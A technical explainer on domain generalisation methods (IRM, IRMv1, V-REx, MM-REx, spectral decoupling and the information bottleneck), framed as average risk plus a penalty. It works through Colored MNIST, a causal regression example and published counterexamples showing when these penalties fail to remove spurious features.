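# Domain generalisation methods as empirical risk minimisation plus a penalty: IRM, V-REx, spectral decoupling and the information bottleneck

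## Training on several domains, and the objective the methods share

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on an unseen source. Each source is a domain (many papers say environment) with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as scans from one hospital or pictures from one camera. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), spectral decoupling (SD) and the information bottleneck are four methods for this problem. They all minimise the average training loss plus a penalty, which grows when the model has some property that the method's designers distrust.

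The standard example of the problem is an image tagger that fails to recognise a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels a commercial tagger gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. For a third cow, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". This suggests that the tagger had learned to rely partly on grass to recognise cows.

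Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The training pictures came from ten locations in the American Southwest, and the test pictures came from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so the error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Scenery is evidently not the only cause, and lighting, for one, also changes from place to place. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes the work as an experiment in which a network learned to tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground, but Beery and colleagues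 trained no such network.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, describes a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in pictures. The cow pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Grass is a strong clue in both, but its strength differs, while the shape of a cow is the same everywhere. Pooling and shuffling the two sets, as is common practice, removes the only sign that grass is an unreliable clue.

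Some notation makes this exact. Domain e has a distribution Pₑ over pairs of an input x and a label y. The risk of a predictor f on that domain is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from Pₑ,

where ℓ scores the error on one example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. When m training domains contribute equally many examples, this average estimates (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f). When they do not, larger domains count for more.

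*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits a predictor into two parts, f = w ∘ Φ. Φ computes the representation, which in a network is the features just before the last layer. The last layer, w, turns the representation into a logit, a raw score that a fixed function then converts to a probability. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every domain, and spurious if that relation changes from domain to domain. A spurious feature can still be the best single predictor of the label in every training domain.

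### The worst-case goal

Arjovsky and colleagues set the target as the lowest possible risk on the worst domain:

minimise over f: max Rₑ(f), over all e in E_all.

Here E_all contains the training domains and every other domain that the model might meet. Taking the maximum over E_all heavily penalises reliance on spurious features, as an example from the same paper shows. Let x₁ be random with variance σ², let y equal x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let x₂ equal y plus noise of variance 1. Then x₁ is a cause of the label and x₂ is an effect of it. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least squares on both inputs gives x₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, leaving x₁ with 0.09 and 0.05, because x₂ is the label plus relatively little noise. In a new domain where x₂ is fixed at a million, any predictor with weight on x₂ has a very large error. Since x₂ could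 be fixed at a still larger value, the predictor's worst-case risk is unbounded. The rule "predict x₁" has a modest error in every domain and is the only linear rule here with a finite worst-case risk.

That argument already restricts E_all, since a new domain can change x₂ but not how y depends on x₁. Some such restriction is necessary, as Ahuja and colleagues prove in two lines. Suppose a method for a two-class problem outputs a predictor f. If E_all is unrestricted, it contains a domain in which the correct label is always the opposite of what f predicts, so f has 100% error there. The same argument applies to the predictor from any other method.

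The methods differ in what they assume about new domains. Arjovsky and colleagues allow new domains to change anything except the average value of the label given its causes, as long as the noise stays within a limit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced V-REx, assumes that changes at test time will be similar in kind to the differences between training domains, but may be larger. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) state the assumption most plainly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*: features that are invariant across the training domains are invariant across all domains. They say that without this assumption, the only option is to collect more domains.

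This is a strong assumption. With only two or three training domains, a feature may keep a steady relation to the label by accident, or because whatever would disturb that relation did not vary. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) cites later work that found cases where methods built on this assumption fail. Ye and colleagues argue that if the risks on all the domains of interest are close to their average, the worst-case risk is barely higher than the mean, and ERM is good enough. Nobody knows beforehand whether the risks will be that close.

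### Average risk plus a penalty

Since no one can compute a maximum over unseen domains, the methods minimise something else:

(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · P(f).

The first term is the average risk over the m training domains. P(f) is the penalty, and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. Ye and colleagues give this form for both IRM and V-REx and note that λ = 0 gives ERM. The family includes many more methods than these four. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) compares nine penalised methods.

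*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) justifies adding a penalty by writing the risk on a new domain as the risk on the training domains plus the gap between the two. The first term of the objective estimates the training risk, and the penalty is a proxy for the gap, which cannot be measured without data from the new domain. Whether the proxy is a good one depends on the assumption behind each method.

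| Method | Penalty P(f) | What it targets | Needs domain labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM (in its practical form, IRMv1) | Average over domains of the squared derivative of Rₑ(w · f) with respect to w, at w = 1 | A predictor whose output one could rescale to lower the risk in some domain | Yes |
| V-REx | Variance of the risks Rₑ(f) across domains | Risks that differ between domains | Yes |
| SD | Half the average squared logit over all training examples | Large logits, which come with very confident predictions | No |
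| Information bottleneck (IB-ERM) | Variance of the representation Φ(x) over all training examples | A representation that varies more than the task requires | No |

A domain label records which domain an example came from. IRM and V-REx need these labels because they compute a separate risk for each domain. SD and IB-ERM don't need them and run on pooled data, but some versions of the bottleneck do. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, uses the labels to compute the variance within each domain before averaging. IB-IRM, which adds the bottleneck penalty to IRMv1's, also needs them.

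Published values of λ can't always be compared directly, because papers differ on what they sum and what they average. Arjovsky and colleagues sum both the risks and the penalties over domains, so dividing everything by m leaves λ unchanged. The V-REx paper sums the risks but adds a single variance, so its weight is m times the weight in the averaged form above. With two domains, a value of 10,000 in that paper corresponds to 5,000 in the averaged form. Ye and colleagues average the risks and sum the penalty terms, so the equivalent weight in the averaged form is m times their λ.

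### Colored MNIST

Most of the methods' early evidence involves one artificial data set, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The construction has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that the model must predict.
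3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.
4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Shape is the invariant feature. Because of step 2, it agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain, so a predictor that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour is the spurious feature. A predictor that uses only colour is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training domains and 10% accurate in the test domain.

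The flipped labels in step 2 make the task hard for ERM. In the pooled training data, with domains of equal size, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour indicate different labels, colour is right in about 65% of cases (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75). A classifier that minimises training errors will therefore always follow colour and ignore shape. In the test domain, a predictor that reversed the colour rule would reach 90% accuracy, above the 75% available from shape, but nothing in the training data would favour that predictor.

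The test domain also lies far outside the range of the training domains. The flip probability is 0.2 in one training domain and 0.1 in the other, but 0.9 in the test domain. To succeed, a method must treat a difference of 0.1 as evidence that the whole correlation could reverse. This inference relies on the assumption about unseen domains, which holds here by construction.

The example also shows what λ has to do. Take the proportion of errors as the risk. The colour predictor has an average training risk of 0.15 and the shape predictor 0.25, so the penalised objective ranks shape above colour only if

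λ · (P(colour) − P(shape)) > 0.10.

The penalty must be larger for colour than for shape, and λ must be large enough for the difference to outweigh ten points of training accuracy. For IRM and V-REx, this difference has to come from the contrast between the two domains. SD and IB-ERM use only the pooled data, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, so any benefit from them must come from some other property of the data or of the training process.

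### What the form leaves open

SD and IRM both add a penalty to the average risk, and both improve on ERM in the test domain, but they produce quite different models. In the comparison reported in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), the paper that introduced SD, the model trained with IRM disregards colour. The model trained with SD, which does not use separate domains, still uses colour, but it has also learned the shape, and the shape tends to prevail at test time.

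The common form, average risk plus a weighted penalty, excludes almost nothing. Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of a network's weights, fits it, as does any other regulariser. Any training objective J fits if P(f) is defined as J minus the average risk and λ is set to 1. Fitting the form is therefore no evidence that two methods share a mechanism. Sener and Koltun can treat the penalty as a generic term because they study how to optimise such objectives, but working out what a model will learn requires examining the specific penalty.

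Even IRMv1 and V-REx, the two methods that compare domains directly, behave differently as λ grows. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied a small model in which a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two weights. They expanded each method's objective around the point where a spurious feature has no influence. If the penalty contributes a suitable second-order term there, the feature's influence disappears once λ passes a finite threshold. If its contribution starts at fourth order, the influence shrinks steadily but some of it remains at any finite λ. Both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties start at fourth order, but their higher-order terms differ. The theory predicts a gradual decline for V-REx, perhaps with a small irregular tail. It predicts that the influence may fall and rise again for IRMv1, with sudden drops at large λ. Wang and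 colleagues found these patterns in simulations with the small model and, broadly, in ReLU neural networks, though the values of λ at which the changes occurred varied with the network. They built their data with known stable and spurious features, so the results are better evidence that the penalties act differently than of how either will act on photographs.

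## Invariant risk minimisation: penalising a classifier that is not optimal in every domain

In the thought experiment about cows and camels, a single last layer can be optimal in both countries if the predictor uses only shape, but not if it also uses grass, because the best weight on grass differs between them. IRM requires such a shared optimum. It looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier w is optimal in every training domain at once, and among such pairs it takes the one with the lowest risk. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a constrained problem, which in averaged form is:

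minimise over Φ and w: (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training domain e.

The problem has two levels, because checking a single candidate Φ requires solving a separate training problem in each domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, the expected label given the representation determines the optimal classifier, so the constraint holds when E[y | Φ(x) = h] is the same in all domains for every value h that the domains share.

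IRM does not require the inputs to have the same distribution in every domain. Some older methods require this of the representation, so in the previous section's regression example they would reject x₁, whose variance differs between domains. Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) looks for a set of inputs whose regression errors have the same distribution in every domain. It also fails on that example, because the noise in the label changes between domains. Minimising the worst training risk fails too. Arjovsky and colleagues show that its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and a regression fitted to any such average still puts most of its weight on x₂.

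The dialogue that closes "Invariant Risk Minimization" suggests when IRM should help. When people label inputs by looking at them, the labelling rule is probably much the same in every domain, and ERM should do well. IRM can help more when the label comes from another source, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

To get something trainable, Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty D(w, Φ, e), which measures how far w is from optimal in domain e:

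(1/m) Σₑ [Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)].

For a linear classifier and squared error, the optimal classifier in a domain has a closed form, wₑ = Gₑ⁻¹ E[Φ(x)y], where Gₑ = E[Φ(x)Φ(x)ᵀ]. The obvious penalty is the squared distance ‖w − wₑ‖², and it turns out to be a bad one. Take the regression example with Φ(x) = (x₁, c·x₂) and w = (1, 0). The prediction is x₁ whatever c is, and c = 0 removes x₂ from the representation. For any other c, the best classifier in a domain with variance σ² is

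wₑ = (1/(σ² + 1), σ²/(c(σ² + 1))).

The smaller c is, the larger the second weight has to be to make up for it. The squared distance is (σ²/(σ² + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²). At σ² = 10 this is about 83 for c = 0.1 and about 8,300 for c = 0.01, yet at c = 0 exactly it is zero. The penalty is discontinuous at the very solution it should reward, and gradient descent would move away from it. (The paper says the penalty approaches zero as c grows. By this formula it falls only to 0.83, but the direction is still wrong.)

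Multiplying through by Gₑ removes the matrix inverse and gives a measure of how badly w violates the normal equations, the conditions that define a least-squares solution:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖Gₑw − E[Φ(x)y]‖².

In the example, the new penalty ‖Gₑ(w − wₑ)‖² equals c²σ⁴, a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0. The drawback is that features on a small scale now contribute little to it because the difference w − wₑ is multiplied by Gₑ. At c = 0.01 and σ² = 10, the penalty is only 0.01, although w is about 91 away from the best classifier.

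Training could also make the penalty vanish without learning anything. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. In principle, this loses no generality, because a flexible Φ can absorb any change of w.

If w can be any fixed vector, it can be (1, 0, …, 0), and then only the first component of Φ matters. That seems to throw away most of the representation. For linear predictors, however, they prove that a weight vector v splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if

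v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every domain e.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when one scales the whole predictor up or down. So a scalar classifier fixed at 1.0 is enough to monitor the constraint, because one only needs to check in each domain whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would lower the risk.

This form no longer depends on least squares. For any differentiable loss, IRMv1 is

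minimise over f: (1/m) Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²].

With squared error the derivative is 2(E[f²] − E[f·y]), so the penalty is four times the normal-equation version. In practice the derivative has to be estimated from small batches, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the derivatives estimated on two independent batches from the same domain.

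### The regression example solved

Recall that x₁ has variance σ², y is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. For a predictor f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, substituting the definitions gives

Rₑ = σ²(a + b − 1)² + σ²(b − 1)² + b²

penalty in domain e = 4(σ²q + b²)², where q = (a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1).

In a single domain, the penalty is zero on an ellipse of weights that includes that domain's least-squares rule. For the penalty to be zero in both domains, the weights must satisfy 10q + b² = 0 and 20q + b² = 0. Subtracting gives q = 0, so b = 0 and therefore a(a − 1) = 0. The only solutions are the predictor x₁ and the null predictor, which always outputs zero. Their average risks are 15 and 30, respectively, so x₁ solves the constrained problem.

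The penalised problem is less tidy. Pooled ERM puts 1/16 on x₁ and 15/16 on x₂. Its average risk is 0.94 and its penalty is 0.34 in each domain, because one domain would like slightly smaller outputs and the other slightly larger ones. The predictor x₁ beats it once 0.94 + 0.34λ exceeds 15, which happens at λ ≈ 41. But these are only two of the available predictors, and others do better than both:

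| Predictor | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Average risk | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM (λ = 0) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| IRMv1 minimiser at λ = 41 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 3.6 | 0.044 |
| IRMv1 minimiser at λ = 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 11.9 | 0.00007 |
| x₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Null predictor | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

At λ = 41, the minimiser has an objective of about 5.4, compared with 15 for x₁ alone, and still puts a weight of more than half on the spurious input. No finite λ makes x₁ alone the exact minimiser, because adding a little weight on x₂ lowers the average risk at a rate of 30 per unit of weight, while the penalty has zero slope there because it is a square that equals zero at that point.

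The formulas also show how fast the spurious weight b shrinks as λ grows. For a given b, the best choice of a reduces the average penalty to 0.4b⁴. Balancing this penalty against the falling risk makes b shrink roughly as the cube root of 1/λ, so halving a small b takes about eight times the λ. Wang and colleagues described this slow, fourth-order decline in their small model.

These values of λ are for squared error. With half the squared error, a common convention, λ must be twice as large to give the same trade-off. With the normal-equation penalty, it must be four times as large.

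### How many domains it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the same problem, in which the label's causes and effects each had ten dimensions. They used eight set-ups, covering every combination of three choices: whether the inputs were the original variables or a scrambled mixture of them, whether a hidden variable influenced the causes, label and effects, and whether the noise that varied between domains was in the label or in its effects. The three training domains had noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and they used the last domain to choose λ.

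They compared the learned weights with the true ones. IRMv1 had the most accurate weights in all eight set-ups, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as causes, which led to small errors on the spurious weights but large errors on the causal ones. These results are good evidence that the penalty works on linear problems of the kind that motivated it. However, the data came from the authors' own model, and the domains differed greatly, by a factor of 25 in noise scale.

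Their theorem asks for more domains than the experiment used. Suppose the label depends linearly on hidden causal variables, plus noise that is independent of them, and the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of those variables and others. If a representation of rank r admits one optimal linear classifier across the training domains, the result also holds in every other domain, provided that there are more than

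d − r + d/r

training domains and that they differ enough from each other. Two random halves of one data set would not count as two, since they have the same distribution. The idea is that each new domain removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions. With 20 inputs and a representation that keeps ten causal dimensions, the formula gives 12. With two inputs and a rank of one it gives 3, although the calculation above needed only two domains. The condition is sufficient, then, but not necessary, and Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic.

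*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the solution of the constrained IRM problem to be the best invariant predictor. In the paper's model, the label is +1 or −1, and the hidden features are normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. This mean is the same in every domain for the invariant features but varies between domains for the dₑ spurious features. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, and leaving aside degenerate cases, the condition is that the number of training domains exceeds dₑ.

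For example, suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for a positive label are (2, 1) in one domain and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both and the sum satisfies the invariance constraint. In general, finding such a combination means solving one linear equation per domain in dₑ unknowns, which is possible as long as there are no more domains than unknowns. Because the combination is informative about the training labels, adding it lowers the training risk, and IRM will select the resulting predictor over the truly invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built only from spurious features can sometimes satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant one.

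Taken literally, this count is a serious problem, since images may have thousands of spurious features and data sets rarely have more than a handful of domains. IRM did well in the synthetic experiment with three domains and ten spurious dimensions, but that was a regression problem in which the domains differed in their noise, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the bound.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about how many training domains are needed, using a different assumption. They suppose that a few parameters generate all the domains and that the probabilities depend on these parameters analytically, which roughly means that their behaviour on any small interval fixes their behaviour everywhere. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two training domains are then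 enough for an invariance in the sense of full IRM to extend to all the others. They show that continuity alone is not enough by constructing a family of domains in which a feature is invariant throughout the first quarter of the parameter range but not beyond it. Even infinitely many training domains from that quarter would not reveal that the invariance fails elsewhere. For the version of IRM with a linear classifier, their positive result needs a continuum of training domains.

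### Zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues' paper is mainly about that gap between full IRM and its linear version. Full IRM requires w to be optimal among all classifiers, while IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the output would help. Arjovsky and colleagues had noticed that predictors that are not invariant might pass this weaker check. The risk term does not always exclude such predictors, which Arjovsky and colleagues had left as an open question.

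The counterexample is a stripped-down Colored MNIST. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit x₁ stands for shape and differs from y with probability α, which is the same in every domain. The bit x₂ stands for colour and differs from y with probability βₑ, which varies. Write a = 1 − 2α and bₑ = 1 − 2βₑ for the correlations of the two bits with the label. For a predictor f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared error, the IRMv1 penalty in domain e is zero when

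w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂·a·bₑ = w₁a + w₂bₑ.

Subtracting the equations for two domains leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One way to satisfy this is w₂ = 0, which leads to the null predictor and to f = a·x₁, the right answer. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a). With that value the terms in bₑ cancel from the original equation, and what remains is

w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²).

This has a solution whenever a² > 1/2, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The resulting predictor uses colour, and its penalty is exactly zero in every domain of the family, so adding domains from that family leaves the penalty at zero. Kamath and colleagues first found the solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, then derived them.

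Whether IRMv1 picks this predictor depends on the training risks. For α = 0.1, with training domains at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, it does. The table gives the weights and the losses, as half the squared error, with "linear IRM" standing for IRMv1 at infinite λ:

| Method | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
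| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM does worse than ERM in the test domain and gives more weight to the spurious bit. Raising λ makes this worse by increasing the weight on x₂ from 0.25 towards 0.33. Extra training domains change which predictor is selected only if they raise the average β above about 0.29, where the predictor that uses colour no longer has the lower risk.

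All three predictors have the sign of x₁ everywhere, so they all classify 90% of the test examples correctly, but they differ in how confident they are. The standard Colored MNIST, the data set on which IRMv1 became well known, could not have revealed the problem because its α of 0.25 is outside the range where the extra solutions exist.

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on coloured digits with both sets of flip rates, using 100 random settings for each. With the standard rates, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. With the rates from the counterexample, it lost this advantage, as the theory suggests, and the two losses were about equal. Exact minimisation would have made IRMv1 worse than ERM. The failure became clearer when they gave the network separate branches for colour and shape and made colour the invariant feature. Cross-entropy has the same flaw for α below about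 0.077, although it was less visible in their experiments.

Even full IRM, without the linear shortcut, can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. In one of the paper's constructions, the inputs x₁ and x₂ take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the expected label is 0.3x₁ given x₁ alone and 0.3x₂ given x₂ alone, so both predictors are invariant. No invariant predictor uses both inputs. The predictor based on x₁ has the same loss in every domain, but x₂ is zero more often in some domains than in others, and a zero gives no information about the label. If x₂ is seldom zero in the training domains, IRM selects the predictor based on x₂, which in the worst domain is no better than always predicting zero. IRM keeps the relation between representation and label fixed across domains, but not the risk, which V-REx works on.

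The other problem is sampling noise. Linear IRM finds the invariant predictor when the shape flip rate is exactly 0.25 in all three domains and the colour flip rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Kamath and colleagues then changed the shape flip rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small changes to the colour flip rates, to imitate a finite sample. No useful predictor satisfies all three constraints exactly at these rates, and linear IRM returns the null predictor. IRMv1 tolerates the noise at small λ, but its predictor collapses abruptly to zero as λ grows. In the regression example, only a very large λ removed the spurious input, so on real data a λ small enough to avoid the collapse may be too small to remove the spurious input.

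### Nonlinear representations

Counting degrees of freedom no longer helps when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. They place a ball around each training domain's mean in the space of spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier is the one that ERM would choose.

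On the training domains this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. When the spurious features have variance 1, the two differ on at most a fraction

p = exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

of the examples, where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 2, p is e⁻¹²⁵. The IRMv1 penalty is of order p², so no practical λ would make it matter. Now take a test domain whose mean is more than about √(ε·dₑ) away from the training means and their mirror images. Nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM solution. If the correlations between spurious features and label are also reversed strongly enough, its error rate exceeds about 97%.

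Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, and they extend the result to several related methods, including the variance penalty of V-REx. Their construction shows that a low training risk and a tiny penalty guarantee nothing about distant domains, but not that training would find a predictor that fails there. They argue that the objective would often favour such a predictor, because its risk is lower on the rare examples outside the balls. But they also note that telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many samples, and with fewer samples the data give no reason to prefer the bad one either. What a network computes that far from its training data depends on its architecture and optimiser, which the theorem does not address.

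Kamath and colleagues add that the example relies on domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They cite Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the domains overlap substantially. That would narrow the scope of both the objection and IRM.

### Low training risk and the extrapolated penalty

A simpler weakness concerns any model that fits its training data well. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low training risk forces the IRMv1 penalty to be small, whatever features the model uses. The argument is short. Let g be the derivative of a domain's risk with respect to the scalar w at w = 1, and suppose that this derivative changes by at most L per unit of w. Moving w by g/L against the slope then lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). Since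 the risk cannot fall below zero,

g² ≤ 2L · Rₑ(f).

If a classifier can use spurious features to bring its risk close to zero in every training domain, the penalty has almost no effect. Large networks can often do this, and in the extreme case they fit every training example.

Their remedy is to apply to the penalty an idea from the V-REx paper, which is to train against imaginary domains that exaggerate the differences between the real ones. That requires a quantity that averages over examples, and the square of an average derivative is not one. So they square first and average afterwards:

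Jₑ(f) = E[(dℓ(w·f(x), y)/dw at w = 1)²].

This is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. One version of the method, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest weighted sum of the Jₑ, where the weights add to one and can be negative down to a chosen limit. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the Jₑ plus a multiple of their variance across domains.

They tested both on a linear problem with five invariant and five spurious inputs and only two training domains, which they made increasingly similar. With noise scales of 0.2 and 1, the average squared error on the invariant weights was 0.80 for IRMv1, 0.50 for v-IRMv1 and 0.22 for mm-IRMv1. With scales of 0.2 and 0.6, the errors rose to 1.42, 1.15 and 1.01. Setting every weight to zero would give an error of 1, so none of the methods usefully recovered the invariant weights in the hardest case.

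On four image data sets with a larger network, the ranking changed. Average test accuracy was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for v-IRMv1 and 68.0% for mm-IRMv1. Most of v-IRMv1's gain came from Colored MNIST, and there was no gain on VLCS, a collection of photographs. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the lower accuracy of mm-IRMv1 to its maximum, which can switch from one domain to another during training and make the gradients unstable.

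The new penalty also lacks the property from which the derivation of IRMv1 began, that the penalty is zero at the invariant solution. When labels are noisy, individual examples have non-zero derivatives even under the correct predictor, and squaring stops them from cancelling. In the regression example, the predictor x₁ has Jₑ = 400 in the domain with σ² = 10 and 1,600 in the other, while pooled ERM has about 73 and 148. Both of the new penalties are therefore larger for x₁ than for ERM, and so is the risk, so ERM has the lower objective at every λ. The label noise differs between domains in this example, whereas Yoshida and Slavakis's own linear test kept it the same in all domains.

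## V-REx: penalising differences in risk between domains

IRM compares the best classifiers of the training domains and leaves the risks free to differ. V-REx compares the risks themselves. It grew out of worst-case training, which assumes that a new domain will be a mixture of the training domains in unknown proportions. If the proportions are q₁, …, q_m, the risk on the mixture is Σₑ qₑRₑ(f). The worst mixture consists entirely of the domain with the highest risk, so

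max over q of Σₑ qₑRₑ(f) = maxₑ Rₑ(f), for qₑ ≥ 0 and Σₑ qₑ = 1.

Minimising the worst-case risk over the training domains, as group distributionally robust optimisation does, does not protect against a domain more extreme than any in training. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's error rates in the training domains are 0.2 and 0.1, both below the shape rule's 0.25. The colour rule therefore has the lower worst-case risk, although it is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain.

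### Negative weights

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues let the weights go below zero, down to some limit −c, while still adding up to one. They call the result minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx). The worst choice of weights now gives −c to every domain except the one with the highest risk, which leaves 1 + (m − 1)c for that one. Therefore

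max over q of Σₑ qₑRₑ(f) = (1 + mc) · maxₑ Rₑ(f) − c · Σₑ Rₑ(f).

Rearranging the right-hand side gives an average risk plus a penalty:

(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · [maxₑ Rₑ(f) − (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f)], with λ = 1 + mc.

The penalty, weighted by λ, is the difference between the worst domain's risk and the average risk across domains. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM, at λ = 1 it is ordinary worst-case training, and above 1 it extrapolates.

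On Colored MNIST, weights of 8 and −7 combine the training flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 into 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, the flip probability in the test domain. Much less extrapolation is enough to give the shape rule a lower worst-case risk than the colour rule. The colour rule's worst extrapolated risk is 0.2 + 0.1c, which exceeds the shape rule's when c is greater than 0.5.

Some of these combinations are not possible domains. If an input has probability 0.1 in one domain and 0.3 in another, weights of 2 and −1 give it a probability of −0.1. In that case, MM-REx still reweights the risks, but the reweighting doesn't correspond to a real distribution.

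Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, criticise this notion of extrapolation because the adversary who picks the weights still has only m choices, one for each domain that could be the worst. The problem therefore looks no harder than worst-case training on the original domains. They instead study a repeated game in which a learner updates its predictor after each new combination of domains, and they measure its regret, which is how much its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed predictor. With negative weights, keeping the regret low becomes NP-hard. They also show that ERM, or a noisy version of it, achieves the best possible worst-case regret as the number of rounds grows. Negative weights alone are therefore no general reason to abandon ERM, though this result doesn't contradict the Colored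 MNIST example, which has a single distant test domain and no chance to update.

### The variance penalty

V-REx replaces the gap with the variance of the risks:

(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · (1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ(f) − R̄)², where R̄ is the average risk.

The variance of the risks is also half their average squared difference over all pairs of domains. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, MM-REx 66.1% and IRMv1 66.9%, compared with 22.3% for worst-case training and 17.1% for ERM. A model trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. V-REx and MM-REx used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRMv1 by looking at the test domain, so these figures show what the penalties can achieve with good settings, not what someone without test data would get.

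Differentiating the objective shows how it is related to MM-REx. A gradient step on V-REx is a step on a weighted sum of the risks, in which domain e has the weight

(1/m) · [1 + 2λ(Rₑ(f) − R̄)].

These weights add up to one, and any domain whose risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the average has a negative weight. For the colour rule at λ = 40, the weights are 2.5 and −1.5, so training increases the loss on the easier domain. V-REx is probably more stable than MM-REx because its weights change smoothly with the risks, whereas those in MM-REx jump whenever a different domain has the highest risk.

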